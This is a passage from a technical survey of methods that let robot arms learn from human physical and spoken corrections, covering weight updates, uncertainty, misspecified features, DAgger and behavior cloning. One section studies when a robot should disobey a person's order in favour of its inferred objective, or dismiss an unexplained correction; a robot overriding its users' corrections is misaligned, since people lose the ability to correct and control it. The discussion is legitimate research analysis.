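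In the 2017 experiment, participants also rated the learning arm easier to work with than the ordinary yielding one (5.1 against 1.25 out of 7) and a better collaborator (4.8 against 1.8). They did not find it more predictable, and one participant's remark may explain why: after a hard enough push, the arm "would seem to fall into another mode". The rule makes this likely, since the weights change gradually but the path the arm scores as best can switch all at once, for example from one side of the laptop to the other. A second try at a task helped people slightly with the ordinary arm and not at all with the learning one, perhaps because the ordinary arm is easier to get used to.

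After each update, the arm replans from the start of the trip rather than from wherever the person has moved it, which helps people follow what it has learned. If the new plan always passed through the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell whether the arm would still take a different path on its own.

### Updating one feature at a time

The slip towards the laptop is an example of the unintended learning that Losey and colleagues warn about. As a remedy, members of the same team proposed in a 2018 paper that the robot assume a person means to change only one feature at any instant. The paper's abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

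Ideally, the arm would predict how changing each feature's weight alone would change its path, then pick the feature whose predicted change best matches the push. That takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues simplify by having the arm pick the feature that changed most and update only its weight. In the mug example, height changed by 2 and laptop closeness by 0.5, so the weights become (0.4, 0.5) and the slip has no effect. The person can still correct something else a moment later, because the arm chooses again at each time step.

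Which feature changed most depends on the units. If the engineer had measured laptop closeness on a scale ten times finer, the totals would be 10 and 15, a change of 5, and the arm would infer that the push was about the laptop. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise their features to the same sensitivity, and anyone using the method has to do the same.

In simulation, the remedy made no difference when the person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident, they had to correct the arm during an average of 3.56 time steps with the remedy and 5.24 with the original rule. Many of the extra corrections undid what the arm had wrongly learned early in the trip.

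Tests with people gave a more mixed result. Twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught a real arm to carry a cup. In one task the arm only carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave final weights clearly closer to the right ones. When only the height weight was wrong, this method kept the angle weight more accurate but learned the height weight less well. This is probably because it treats a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it as a correction to the angle alone, so the push's information about height is lost.

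In both tasks the arm made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants agreed that they had less to undo. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. The remedy is therefore worth using when several things may be wrong at once, mainly because it gives the arm better weights for later trips.

### Keeping track of how sure the robot is

Both versions of the rule give the arm a single set of weights without recording how much evidence supports each weight. In an example from Losey and O'Malley's *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), a person pushes the arm away from a laptop that happens to be next to a side table. The arm learns to avoid both, though the person may not mind coffee passing over the side table.

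Their solution is a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for updating an estimate together with its uncertainty. It replaces the fixed step size with a gain $K$ that the arm recalculates for each correction. For one weight, and leaving out a term that lets the person's preferences drift, the calculation is

$$K = \frac{P H}{H^2 P + N}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1 - K H)\,P$$

$P$ is the variance of the arm's estimate, $N$ is how noisy the person's corrections are, and $H$ is how strongly the feature on the arm's best path responds to a change in the weight. If $P$ starts at 1 and $N$ and $H$ stay at 1, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third, and the variance shrinks to the same fractions. A clumsy push after twenty good ones therefore changes the weight much less than an early push does. If the laptop is so far from the path that its weight makes no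 difference, $H$ and the gain are both 0, and the arm remains as unsure about laptops as it was before.

The arm can use its uncertainty in two ways. While it is learning, it can choose a starting position, or a scene in a simulator, where a correction would reduce that uncertainty most. In Losey and O'Malley's example, the arm starts between the laptop and the table if it is equally unsure about both, and nearer the table if it is less sure about the table. Once people stop correcting it, the arm can plan cautiously. It takes its best estimate of the weights and several other sets, which lie one standard deviation from that estimate in different directions, and plans for the set that gives the worst outcome. With two uncertain weights, there are five sets in total.

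The tests of the learning part used 48 simulated scenes and a simulated person whose corrections were biased, moving only the worst point of each path towards the ideal. The filter learned faster than the fixed-step rule. Choosing the scenes helped most when the arm already knew one weight well and was unsure about the other. No real people took part, so the evidence is weaker than for the one-feature rule, but the cautious planning is attractive for any arm that will work unwatched.

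The variances cover only the features on the arm's list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that methods that track uncertainty also fail if the right feature is missing, because they compare the available hypotheses without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

### Reading several corrections together

People often need more than one push to get what they want, and the first may make something else worse. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm away from the wet patch but also closer to the other arm, which squeezes the bag. A second push restores the gap. A robot that treats each push separately learns from the first that squeezing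 the bag is fine. A robot that instead waits to learn from the final path learns nothing until the task is over, and that path may still not be right in every respect.

The method instead scores the whole series of $K$ pushes under each candidate set of weights:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \delta^{K-t} R(\xi_H^t; \theta) - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a_H^t \rVert^2$$

$R$ is the reward of the path after push $t$, $a_H^t$ is the push, and $\delta$ gives earlier paths less influence. The last term subtracts the person's effort. The robot compares this score with the best score that a person with those weights could have reached in the same number of pushes. Candidate weights are plausible if the actual pushes score close to that best. Finding the best series of pushes is slow, so the robot does it in advance for a library of candidates. During contact, it only has to score the actual pushes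 and compare.

Nine people corrected a real pair of robot arms, five times each, and the system had to identify their objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it interpreted the pushes together, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it interpreted each push separately, which is no better than guessing. In a browser-based task with 15 people, using only the final path worked about as well as using the full sequence when people corrected one robot, but much worse when they corrected two.

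This method is probably unnecessary for a single arm that carries mugs. It matters when a person can't fix everything in one movement, as with two arms or a heavy load. The results also come from a choice among three objectives the researchers had written down, which is much easier than finding weights that could take any value.

### Using only the direction of a push

The methods so far rely on how far a push moves the path, which people find hard to judge. If the ideal height is 10 centimetres and the mug is at 14, pressing it down to anywhere between 6 and 14 is an improvement. If the mug is at 11, only heights between 9 and 11 are better. The closer the arm gets to what the person wants, the easier it is to overshoot and teach it the wrong thing. Jin, Murphey and colleagues therefore use only the direction of the push in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020). Any downward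 push counts as "lower", whatever its size.

The arm starts with a box containing all the weights the engineer considers possible, takes a point inside it as its guess, and plans the best path for that guess. Because the path is already the best one under the guess, a tiny push in any direction leaves its cost almost unchanged. Under the weights the person has in mind, the person's push lowers the cost. The guess therefore lies on the boundary between weights that make the push an improvement and weights that make it a mistake. The arm cuts the box along that boundary and keeps the side where the push is an improvement.

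In the mug example, suppose a slight push changes height, laptop closeness and length in the proportions −2, +0.5 and +0.15. The push is an improvement only if

$$2\,\theta_{\text{height}} > 0.15 + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{laptop}}$$

The old weights of 0.2 and 0.5 make the two sides equal, as they should. The arm discards every pair that fails the inequality. A pair such as (0.6, 0.9) survives, although it gives the laptop more weight than before. Under the first rule, the clumsy push lowered the laptop weight. Now the arm infers from the same push only that height matters enough, relative to the laptop, to justify the slip.

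For its next guess, the arm takes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Any cut through that point removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the region's volume, where $r$ is the number of weights, whichever way the person pushes. That gives a maximum number of corrections:

$$K = \frac{r \log(R/\epsilon)}{-\log(1 - 1/r)}$$

$R$ is the largest size a weight can have and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy the engineer asks for. With an accuracy of 0.1, the robot needs at most 55 corrections to learn four weights of up to 5, at most 83 for five weights of up to 4, and at most 7 for two weights of up to 1, as in the mug example.

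Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the person's true weights, but the guarantee only limits the volume of the remaining region. With two weights, a strip 1 unit long and 0.04 wide is small enough to meet the limit, yet one weight could still lie almost anywhere along its length. The theorem also requires each push, or the average of several, to point in an improving direction. The region never grows, so one wrong cut permanently excludes the true weights. Under the first rule, a later push could correct the error.

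In practice, people needed far fewer corrections than the limits. Seventeen volunteers from an engineering college, all new to the task, used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to reach around an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate. The study compared the directional method with the earlier rule.

| | Directional | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds, arm | 98% | 80% |
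| Successful rounds, drone | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per success, arm | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Corrections per success, drone | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The gap is large, but the interface probably widened it, because the software measured the strength of a correction for the earlier rule by how long the participant held down a key. People can feel how hard they push on a real arm, so the gap may be smaller there. The researchers also tried the method on a real drone. After some practice in the simulator, a newcomer to their work taught it to fly through a gate with three corrections.

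The games ended once the robot moved correctly, usually well before the weights were right. In a separate simulation of a pendulum, the path settled after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. The earlier rule sometimes settled on the wrong weights and still produced the right path. An arm trained that way would look fully trained, and the error would show only when somebody moved the laptop.

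### When the person steps in

All of these methods compare the corrected path with the one the robot had planned, and ignore what the robot did before the push. That earlier motion can help show what the person wants. If the mug has been high since the start of the trip and the person pushes it down only as it nears the laptop, they probably weren't objecting to its height alone.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that when people correct a robot depends on its preceding motion as well as its current position. Combining correction timing with position data helped identify the person's goal early. Timing added little once the gripper's final position was known, because that position nearly reveals the goal.

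*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) converts both the timing and the content of a correction into pairs of better and worse moments. Each point on the corrected path counts as better than the matching point on the path it replaced. Before the correction, each moment counts as better than the next, on the assumption that the motion looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. A small neural network then learns a score for the robot's behavior that agrees with these pairs.

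They used 876 corrections from 120 people who had watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. Pairs from after the correction were the best single source for finding the person's goal, and pairs from before it were the best for predicting how soon the person would step in. In the runs used to choose settings, the average error in predicting that moment was about 0.9 seconds with the earlier pairs and about 1.2 seconds with the later ones. A model that used both kinds did about as well on each test as the better kind alone, and it worked equally well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

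They also tried a more elaborate theory, in which the motion first looks better and then gets worse, but it predicted less well than the simple decline. When they shuffled the scores before the correction, predictions became worse for five of the six models, so the order of events matters.

The prediction test is easier than the job a deployed robot would face. Every recording contained a correction, so the model only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether they would. The model also received the true goal. A deployed robot would have to interpret the times when nobody steps in, which might mean that the person approves of the motion or has stopped watching. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so nobody knows whether learning from timing would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

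## Checking what the robot has concluded from a few corrections

The arm updates its weights after every push, even when several features explain the push equally well or none explains it. Anyone who relies on the arm afterwards needs a way to tell these cases from the ones where it has learned what the person meant.

### Two explanations for one push

Suppose the arm carries the mug high and passes close to the laptop. The person pulls it down and to the side, which leaves the mug lower and also farther from the laptop. The arm considers two explanations, "keep the mug low" and "keep away from the laptop", and gives each a starting probability of 0.5. A person with either preference might well have made this push, so let its probability be 0.8 in both cases. Bayes' rule then gives

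$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The push has told the arm nothing about which explanation is right. The next day there is no laptop on the table, and the person presses the mug down anyway. Someone who wants the mug low would do this with probability 0.8, but someone who only cares about the laptop has little reason to, so let that probability be 0.1. Now

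$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{both pushes}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

If the person had repeated the original push fifty times with the laptop in the same place, the probability would still be 0.5. Repetition helps a little if one explanation fits slightly better. If the push had a probability of 0.8 under one explanation and 0.7 under the other, the arm would need 16 identical pushes to learn as much as it did from the one push over the bare table. Even 16 is too low if the person makes the same sideways slip every time, because the calculation treats the pushes as independent. Someone with time for only five corrections should spread them over different tables, starting positions and mugs.

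The person can also change the scene instead of the robot's path. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person slides the laptop away, the arm's height, posture and path length stay the same, so the edit can only be about the laptop.

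They tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where the arm had to avoid only the laptop. When the examples showed the arm moving away, none of the four models could distinguish the laptop from the cup. When the examples showed the laptop moving away, one model learned a cost close to the right one. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth, an older method that lacked the necessary information about objects, could not link the cost to the laptop. The successful model started with hand-built measurements of the gripper's position relative to each object. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so nobody knows yet whether people annoyed by a robot arm would think to move the laptop.

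Examples of what the person doesn't mind also help. In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when the cup was open. The researchers added an equal number of examples in which the arm carried a closed cup and the person had no preference. Two of the models then learned almost perfectly that a closed cup could go anywhere.

### When none of the explanations is right

Suppose the person pushes the arm because the mug is about to pass over their lap. The arm has no feature for distance from people, so neither of its explanations fits, a problem called misspecification of the hypothesis space. Say the push has probability 0.02 under "keep the mug low" and 0.01 under "keep away from the laptop". If the two explanations started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The rule divides by the total over the listed explanations, so the results don't show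 how badly both fit. The arm now favours carrying the mug low, even though the push had nothing to do with height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its explanations fit as well as which one fits best. They call this estimate situational confidence and represent it by the parameter $\beta$ in the usual model of an imperfect person:

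$$P(u_H \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta}$$

$C_\theta$ is the cost, under weights $\theta$, of the motion that the push $u_H$ produces, plus a penalty for the person's effort. If $\beta$ is 0, every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. If $\beta$ is very large, people make only the best possible pushes. Engineers normally fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behavior. They reason that someone whose behavior looks random under every available objective probably has an objective that isn't among them.

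When a person demonstrates a whole task, the robot can take its time and compute a probability for each combination of $\theta$ and $\beta$. During a push it can't, so it uses a shortcut based on how economical the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for effort. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the person's push has a squared strength of 25. If they pressed almost straight down, the gentlest push that lowers the mug equally might have a squared strength of 24, which makes $\hat\beta$ 3.5. If they pushed mainly sideways, a push of squared strength 4 might have lowered the mug just as much, which makes $\hat\beta$ about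 0.17. A person who wanted the mug lower would probably not have pushed so much harder than necessary.

The size of $\hat\beta$ means little by itself because it depends on $\lambda$. The researchers therefore recorded 12 people making pushes with known purposes, and compared the $\hat\beta$ values for pushes about features the robot had with those for pushes about features it lacked. The robot uses this comparison to estimate the probability that its features explain a new push, and scales the usual weight update by roughly that probability. For example, a push that lowers the mug's height total from 6 to 4 would normally raise the height weight by 0.2, but with a probability of 0.1 the increase is only 0.02.

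Another 12 people then corrected a real arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the arm lacked the feature that the person was correcting. In those tasks the confidence estimate reduced the arm's regret (p = 0.001), and in the others it made no difference. With the estimate, participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't find that the robot completed the task better or understood them better. This is unsurprising, because an arm that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

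The method fails when the wrong feature happens to explain a person's input. In a test with full demonstrations, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature that the robot lacked. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was rightly low. From another, some people's paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues describe this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The problem gets worse as the hypothesis space grows, since a robot with enough features, or a large neural network, can explain almost any single push. The researchers expect that only many varied inputs will expose the mistake, as in the example of the two pushes.

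The robot's confidence can also be low when it has the right feature but people don't move as its model expects. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature favoured lowering it at once and then moving along the tabletop. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy. The robot identified the objective more clearly after pooling all 12 demonstrations. The method can't distinguish an incomplete list of features from a wrong model of how people move, so the engineer has to work out which is the cause.

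### Teaching the robot a missing feature

Once the robot has detected that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches the feature directly instead of demonstrating the whole task. For the laptop, they place the arm above it and move the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then do the same in other directions and from other heights. Each of these movements is a *feature trace*. The robot assumes that the feature's value falls from close to 1 at the start of a trace to close to 0 at the end.

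A small neural network $\phi$ learns the feature from pairs of moments. For two positions $s$ and $s'$ on the same trace, training pushes up the probability that the earlier one scores higher:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This produces a lot of data with little human effort. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, which makes 741 pairs per trace. Ten traces give 7,410 pairs, and 90 more pairs that encourage equal values at all the starting points and at all the end points bring the total to 7,500. The robot then adds the new feature to its cost function with a weight of zero, goes back to the push it couldn't explain and updates the weight in the usual way.

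On a real arm, ten expert traces were enough to teach features such as distance from the laptop, and the learned features worked well even at positions far from the traces. The method learned a harder feature, which discouraged the arm from passing between two objects, only roughly. It also learned better cost functions than a method that trained a network on full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve non-experts taught three features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's.

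This suggests that people can teach a feature once they know which one to teach. But the researchers told participants which feature to teach, and all 12 had technical backgrounds. A person who pushes the mug away on impulse may not know whether the laptop, the papers beside it or the arm's speed bothered them. Comfort would be hard to teach even for someone who knew it was the issue.

The teaching also takes time. In one comparison, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) required ten feature demonstrations for every missing feature before corrections could begin, so an arm without features for the laptop, the table and the cup would need 30. The robot must first detect that a feature is missing. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), it asks for a new feature only when $\hat\beta$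 falls below a threshold, so it will not ask if a wrong feature explains the push well.

Sometimes the robot already has the feature it needs but has tied it to a location instead of an object. If a laptop never moved during training, for example, the robot may have learned to avoid that spot without learning that the feature belonged to the laptop. When somebody moves the laptop and then has to correct the arm, the method in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shifts the planned and corrected paths back to where the laptop used to be. If a known feature explains the correction there, that feature belongs to the laptop. This check is worth running before asking anyone for ten new traces.

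### What else the person could have done

A robot that accounts for every relevant feature can still draw the wrong conclusion, because what a choice shows about someone's preferences depends on which alternatives they noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

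The same can happen to someone who can barely reach the arm. Suppose they can steer the mug only along paths that pass 2 or 5 centimetres from the laptop, and they choose 5. The robot assumes they could have chosen 5, 20 or 40 centimetres. Because 5 is the smallest distance on its list, it concludes that they want the coffee near the laptop, when they actually want it farther away. If the list had also included 2 centimetres, the robot would still underestimate how much they care about distance, but it would at least account for the closer path they rejected.

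Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds with lava. The robot's average regret, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, was 0.23 when its list contained all the real options plus better ones that the person didn't have. It was 2.06 when the two lists only partly overlapped and only the robot's list included the best option. The median regret was zero in every type of mismatch they tried, so most wrong lists caused no regret and a few caused a lot. They suggest that giving the robot too many options is safer than giving it too few. That seems right, though the peanut mistake also comes from a list that is too long. The robot could ask "Could you have moved it farther?" before learning from a push that looks odd.

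These experiments used simulated demonstrations rather than corrections, and mostly random lists. In the one test with a realistic human habit, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's inference was poor. People who correct a mug-carrying arm probably have the same habit, since few would steer the mug somewhere other than the coaster to teach the robot about the laptop.

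### What a handful of corrections can achieve

Most of these methods need a cost function with a short list of features, which a pretrained policy doesn't have. The system that Bahety and colleagues built writes a new cost function for each kind of correction and uses it to steer the policy, whose network stays unchanged. The cost function has a gate, which switches it on only in the situations where the correction applies:

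$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

Suppose someone takes over the robot's arm and says, "Keep the coffee away from the laptop." A vision-language model picks out the mug, the laptop and the coaster, and the system tracks each as a set of 3D points. The model might then write a gate that equals 1 when the mug is within 30 centimetres of the laptop and 0 otherwise. It might also write a correction term that measures how many centimetres the mug falls short of a 15-centimetre clearance, and a task term that measures progress towards the coaster.

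The system sets its steering threshold from the recorded takeover. If the mug was 12, 8 and 5 centimetres from the laptop just before the person stepped in, the scores (gate times correction term) were 3, 7 and 10. The lowest, 3, becomes the threshold, and on later trips the system steers whenever the score exceeds it. The system also requires the average score to be lower while the person was in control than just before. If the mug was 13, 18 and 25 centimetres away during the takeover, the scores were 2, 0 and 0, so this cost passes. When the system steers, it samples several short motions from the policy, predicts where each would move the points and runs the one with the lowest cost.

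The other check requires the score to have exceeded the threshold at least once before the takeover. This is a weak test, because the threshold is the lowest score from those same moments. A cost about the mug's height could also pass both checks if the person happened to lower the mug while steering it away. After a single takeover, the choice between the two explanations therefore depends mostly on what the person said. A later takeover that left the height unchanged would show that the height explanation was wrong.

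On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, robots using this method completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The advantage over the unadapted policy was not statistically clear when the objects were in new positions within the same scene. In simulation, five to eight corrections per task clearly improved performance in unfamiliar scenes. On a coffee-mug task, success reached 84% after eight corrections and stayed near that level with up to 30.

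The cost functions can describe only spatial relations between things the cameras can see, so they can't express how hard the gripper presses or, presumably, whether an opaque mug is full. Errors in finding the objects, tracking them or predicting their motion can trigger steering at the wrong time or lead the system to select the wrong motion. Choosing the best sampled motion also doesn't help if none of them is good.

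Recognising when a correction applies is harder than the steam-handle tests suggest, because the researchers in those tests steered the arm straight at the handle. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition on moments when people had actually stepped in. A person used a handheld controller to make small adjustments while a humanoid robot stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. A classifier trained on eight to ten such runs per task learned to predict when a correction was about to start. For the marker task, it detected 17 of the 36 correction onsets held out from training.

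A classifier trained on moments during the corrections never switched on in ten runs without a person, presumably because the person had already changed the robot's position by those moments. One trained on the five moments before each correction switched on in all ten. Switching on at some point in a run is a much easier test than catching each onset, so the same approach can score ten out of ten on one measure and under half on the other.

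The human adjustments also narrowed the search for a better motion. They mostly used only two or three of the seven possible directions of joint movement, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) then searched within those directions. Success rose from 12 of 36 trials with no corrections to 27. When the robot learned to copy the adjustments instead, it succeeded in 11. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the copying version could use all seven directions. The researchers also trained a copying version restricted to the same directions, and it chose different and larger adjustments than the reward-trained version, but they report no success rate for it. Even so, people's corrections seem to have been better evidence of when and in which directions to adjust than of how far.

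### Obeying the push or following the inferred objective

The copying result bears on an older question. When a correction and the robot's estimate of what the person wants point to different actions, which should it follow? Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse a person who gives an order in each round and a robot that may follow it or not. They measure the advantage of disobeying as

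$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward by the person's own standards. If the robot's model of the person is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the objective never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better whenever the person makes mistakes, because it can average them out. Suppose someone wants the mug at 10 centimetres and three imprecise pushes leave it at 8, 13 and 9. An arm that obeys the latest push carries the mug at 9, while one that averages the three carries it at 10. Only with a person who never errs is plain obedience the best policy.

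The result depends on the robot having the right features. In this analysis, a robot that infers the objective follows an order only if some set of weights makes the order the best available action. Suppose an arm's cost function contains only path length, with a weight that can't be negative, and a person orders the arm to carry coffee round a laptop. No weight on length makes a 1.1-metre detour better than a 0.8-metre direct path, so the arm treats the order as a mistake and carries the coffee over the keyboard, however often the person repeats the order.

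In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and in time still did better than a robot that always obeyed. An extra feature can do little harm because the robot eventually learns to ignore it, but the robot cannot learn a missing feature from the data. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. However, a rich hypothesis space has also been found to make misspecification harder to detect. For a robot that works beside people, an engineer should probably accept this drawback, since a robot with too many features at least tends to obey.

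They also propose a test for missing features. For an initial period the robot obeys every order. For each one, it also computes what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot that picks the weights that best fit the order should nearly always comply with a first order, so if it would have complied with only six of the first ten, its features are probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In simulation, a robot with a ten-order trial period did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

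This advice appears to conflict with one of the options in the situational-confidence work, where an assistive robot may dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its planned task. Both approaches assume that the robot's list of features is incomplete, but one has the robot obey the person and the other has it ignore them. For the mug, the arm can keep to the person's corrected path for the rest of this trip, but leave the weights it will use on later trips unchanged until it knows why they pushed. If it dismissed the push entirely, it would move the coffee back towards the laptop, and the person would have to hold the arm away.

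A robot still should not always obey. Milli and colleagues mention a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. A robot arm also needs a limit, fixed in advance, that keeps it from following a push that would swing hot coffee into someone, however well its model explains the push.

### Corrections that are factually wrong

A push expresses a preference, but a spoken correction often contains a claim about the world, which can be false. Someone may say, "The saltshaker is in cabinet 2", when it isn't. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) let a simulated household robot accept such a claim, reject it, look for itself or ask the speaker. The robot estimates the expected loss of each response and picks the one with the smallest.

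If the claim has an even chance of being true and either kind of mistake has a loss of 1, accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking 0.10, so the robot looks. In one example, it opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. The same rule can make a robot check a claim that is probably true. Suppose someone says the mug is empty, and the robot arm estimates a 90% chance that they are right. If spilling coffee on a laptop has a loss of 20 and a needless detour has a loss of 1, accepting the claim has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and rejecting it 0.9. Looking into the mug has a loss of only 0.10, so it is clearly worthwhile.

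Half the claims in the experiments were true, so a robot that accepted everything was right 50% of the time. A robot that always looked was always right. Giving the robot a rough idea of where objects usually are, based on counts from training games, let it skip many of the checks, but it made 4 wrong decisions in 340 unseen scenarios. A robot that could look showed no clear saving over one that had the same knowledge but could only accept, reject or ask.

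In the simulation, opening a cabinet produced a complete written list of its contents, so looking inside was unusually reliable. A real camera could miss a saltshaker behind a plate, and the robot would then reject a true correction. The simulation also involved no real people, cameras or robots, and every method eventually finished every task, so a false claim only slowed the robot down.

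## Retraining the robot's policy on corrections

Engineers who want a neural policy to learn from corrections can add cost functions around the network, as Bahety and colleagues do, or train the network itself. Training can change any part of the robot's behavior, including parts that nobody designed a feature for, but it is slow. An average round took Amin and colleagues about 200 hours of computing on a high-end Nvidia chip. Someone who steers the mug away from the laptop today may have to do it again on every trip until the robot is retrained.

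### Why copying demonstrations is fragile

Training usually starts with *behavior cloning*, in which the network learns from demonstrations to predict what a person did at each moment. Suppose the mug stays at least 20 centimetres from the laptop in all fifty recorded trips. On the robot's own trip, the gripper closes slightly off-centre and the mug drifts to 15 centimetres. No recording shows what to do from there, so the network's next action is more likely to be wrong. A wrong action may take the mug to 10 centimetres, where the recordings help even less. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Amin and colleagues say it explains why robots trained only on demonstrations commonly reach a 50% success rate fairly easily but rarely succeed every time.

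The classic worst-case analysis, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out before challenging it, puts numbers on the problem. A trip has $H$ steps, and each step can earn one point. On the demonstrator's own trips, the policy would act differently from the demonstrator on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps. Up to a constant factor, the policy's average shortfall in points is then at most

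$$\epsilon H^2$$

With an error of 0.01 per step over 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is every point available. It has one factor of $H$ because a mistake can happen at any step, and another because the demonstrations don't guarantee how the policy will behave after a mistake, so the policy may lose the points for all the remaining steps. The bound is loose at these numbers. For example, if mistakes come independently and the first one ruins the rest of the trip, the policy still loses about 37 points on average.

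The bound is much lower for a policy that people have corrected on the states it reaches itself. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The shortfall is then at most about

$$\mu\,\epsilon H$$

This comes to 1 instead of 100 if a wrong action loses one point, as when a mug drifts a few centimetres off course. But if the mug empties over the keyboard, nothing the demonstrator does afterwards can save the trip, so $\mu$ is close to 100, the bound is back at 100, and learning from corrections has no advantage in this analysis.

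### DAgger and its human-gated version

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the standard way to get such corrections in 2011. Their algorithm, *DAgger*, repeats a simple loop:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run the robot, and record every state it reaches.
3. Have a person state what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

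Because the policy controls the robot during recording, the recorded states include those its own mistakes lead to. If the mug drifts to 15 centimetres from the laptop, the person's correction at that point shows how to move it back.

The loop is awkward on a real robot. The arms that Amin and colleagues use take 50 commands a second, so a 15-second trip has 750 states, and the person would have to specify the right joint positions for each without feeling their effect. Meanwhile the robot keeps following its own plan, even if that takes it over the keyboard.

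*Human-gated DAgger*, or HG-DAgger, replaces the questions with takeovers. The person decides when each one starts and ends. Only the stretches under human control go into the training data, with the person's actions as the right answers. This is easier for the person and safer for the laptop. But the robot gets no answers for the stretches where nobody stepped in, so the original loop's guarantee doesn't carry over directly. The method also relies on the person to step in at the right moment and to act well while in control.

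### Whether the robot needs a live teacher

Foster and colleagues argue that the classic analysis overstates the advantage of a live teacher over plain copying, because it assumes a crude way of training. It judges the policy only by how often it picks the wrong action. In practice engineers usually minimise the *log loss*, which adds up

$$\log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid x)}$$

over all the recorded steps, where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action $a$ in state $x$. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the network pays heavily for finding the demonstrator's action very unlikely.

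For a policy trained this way, they prove that the shortfall is at most

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

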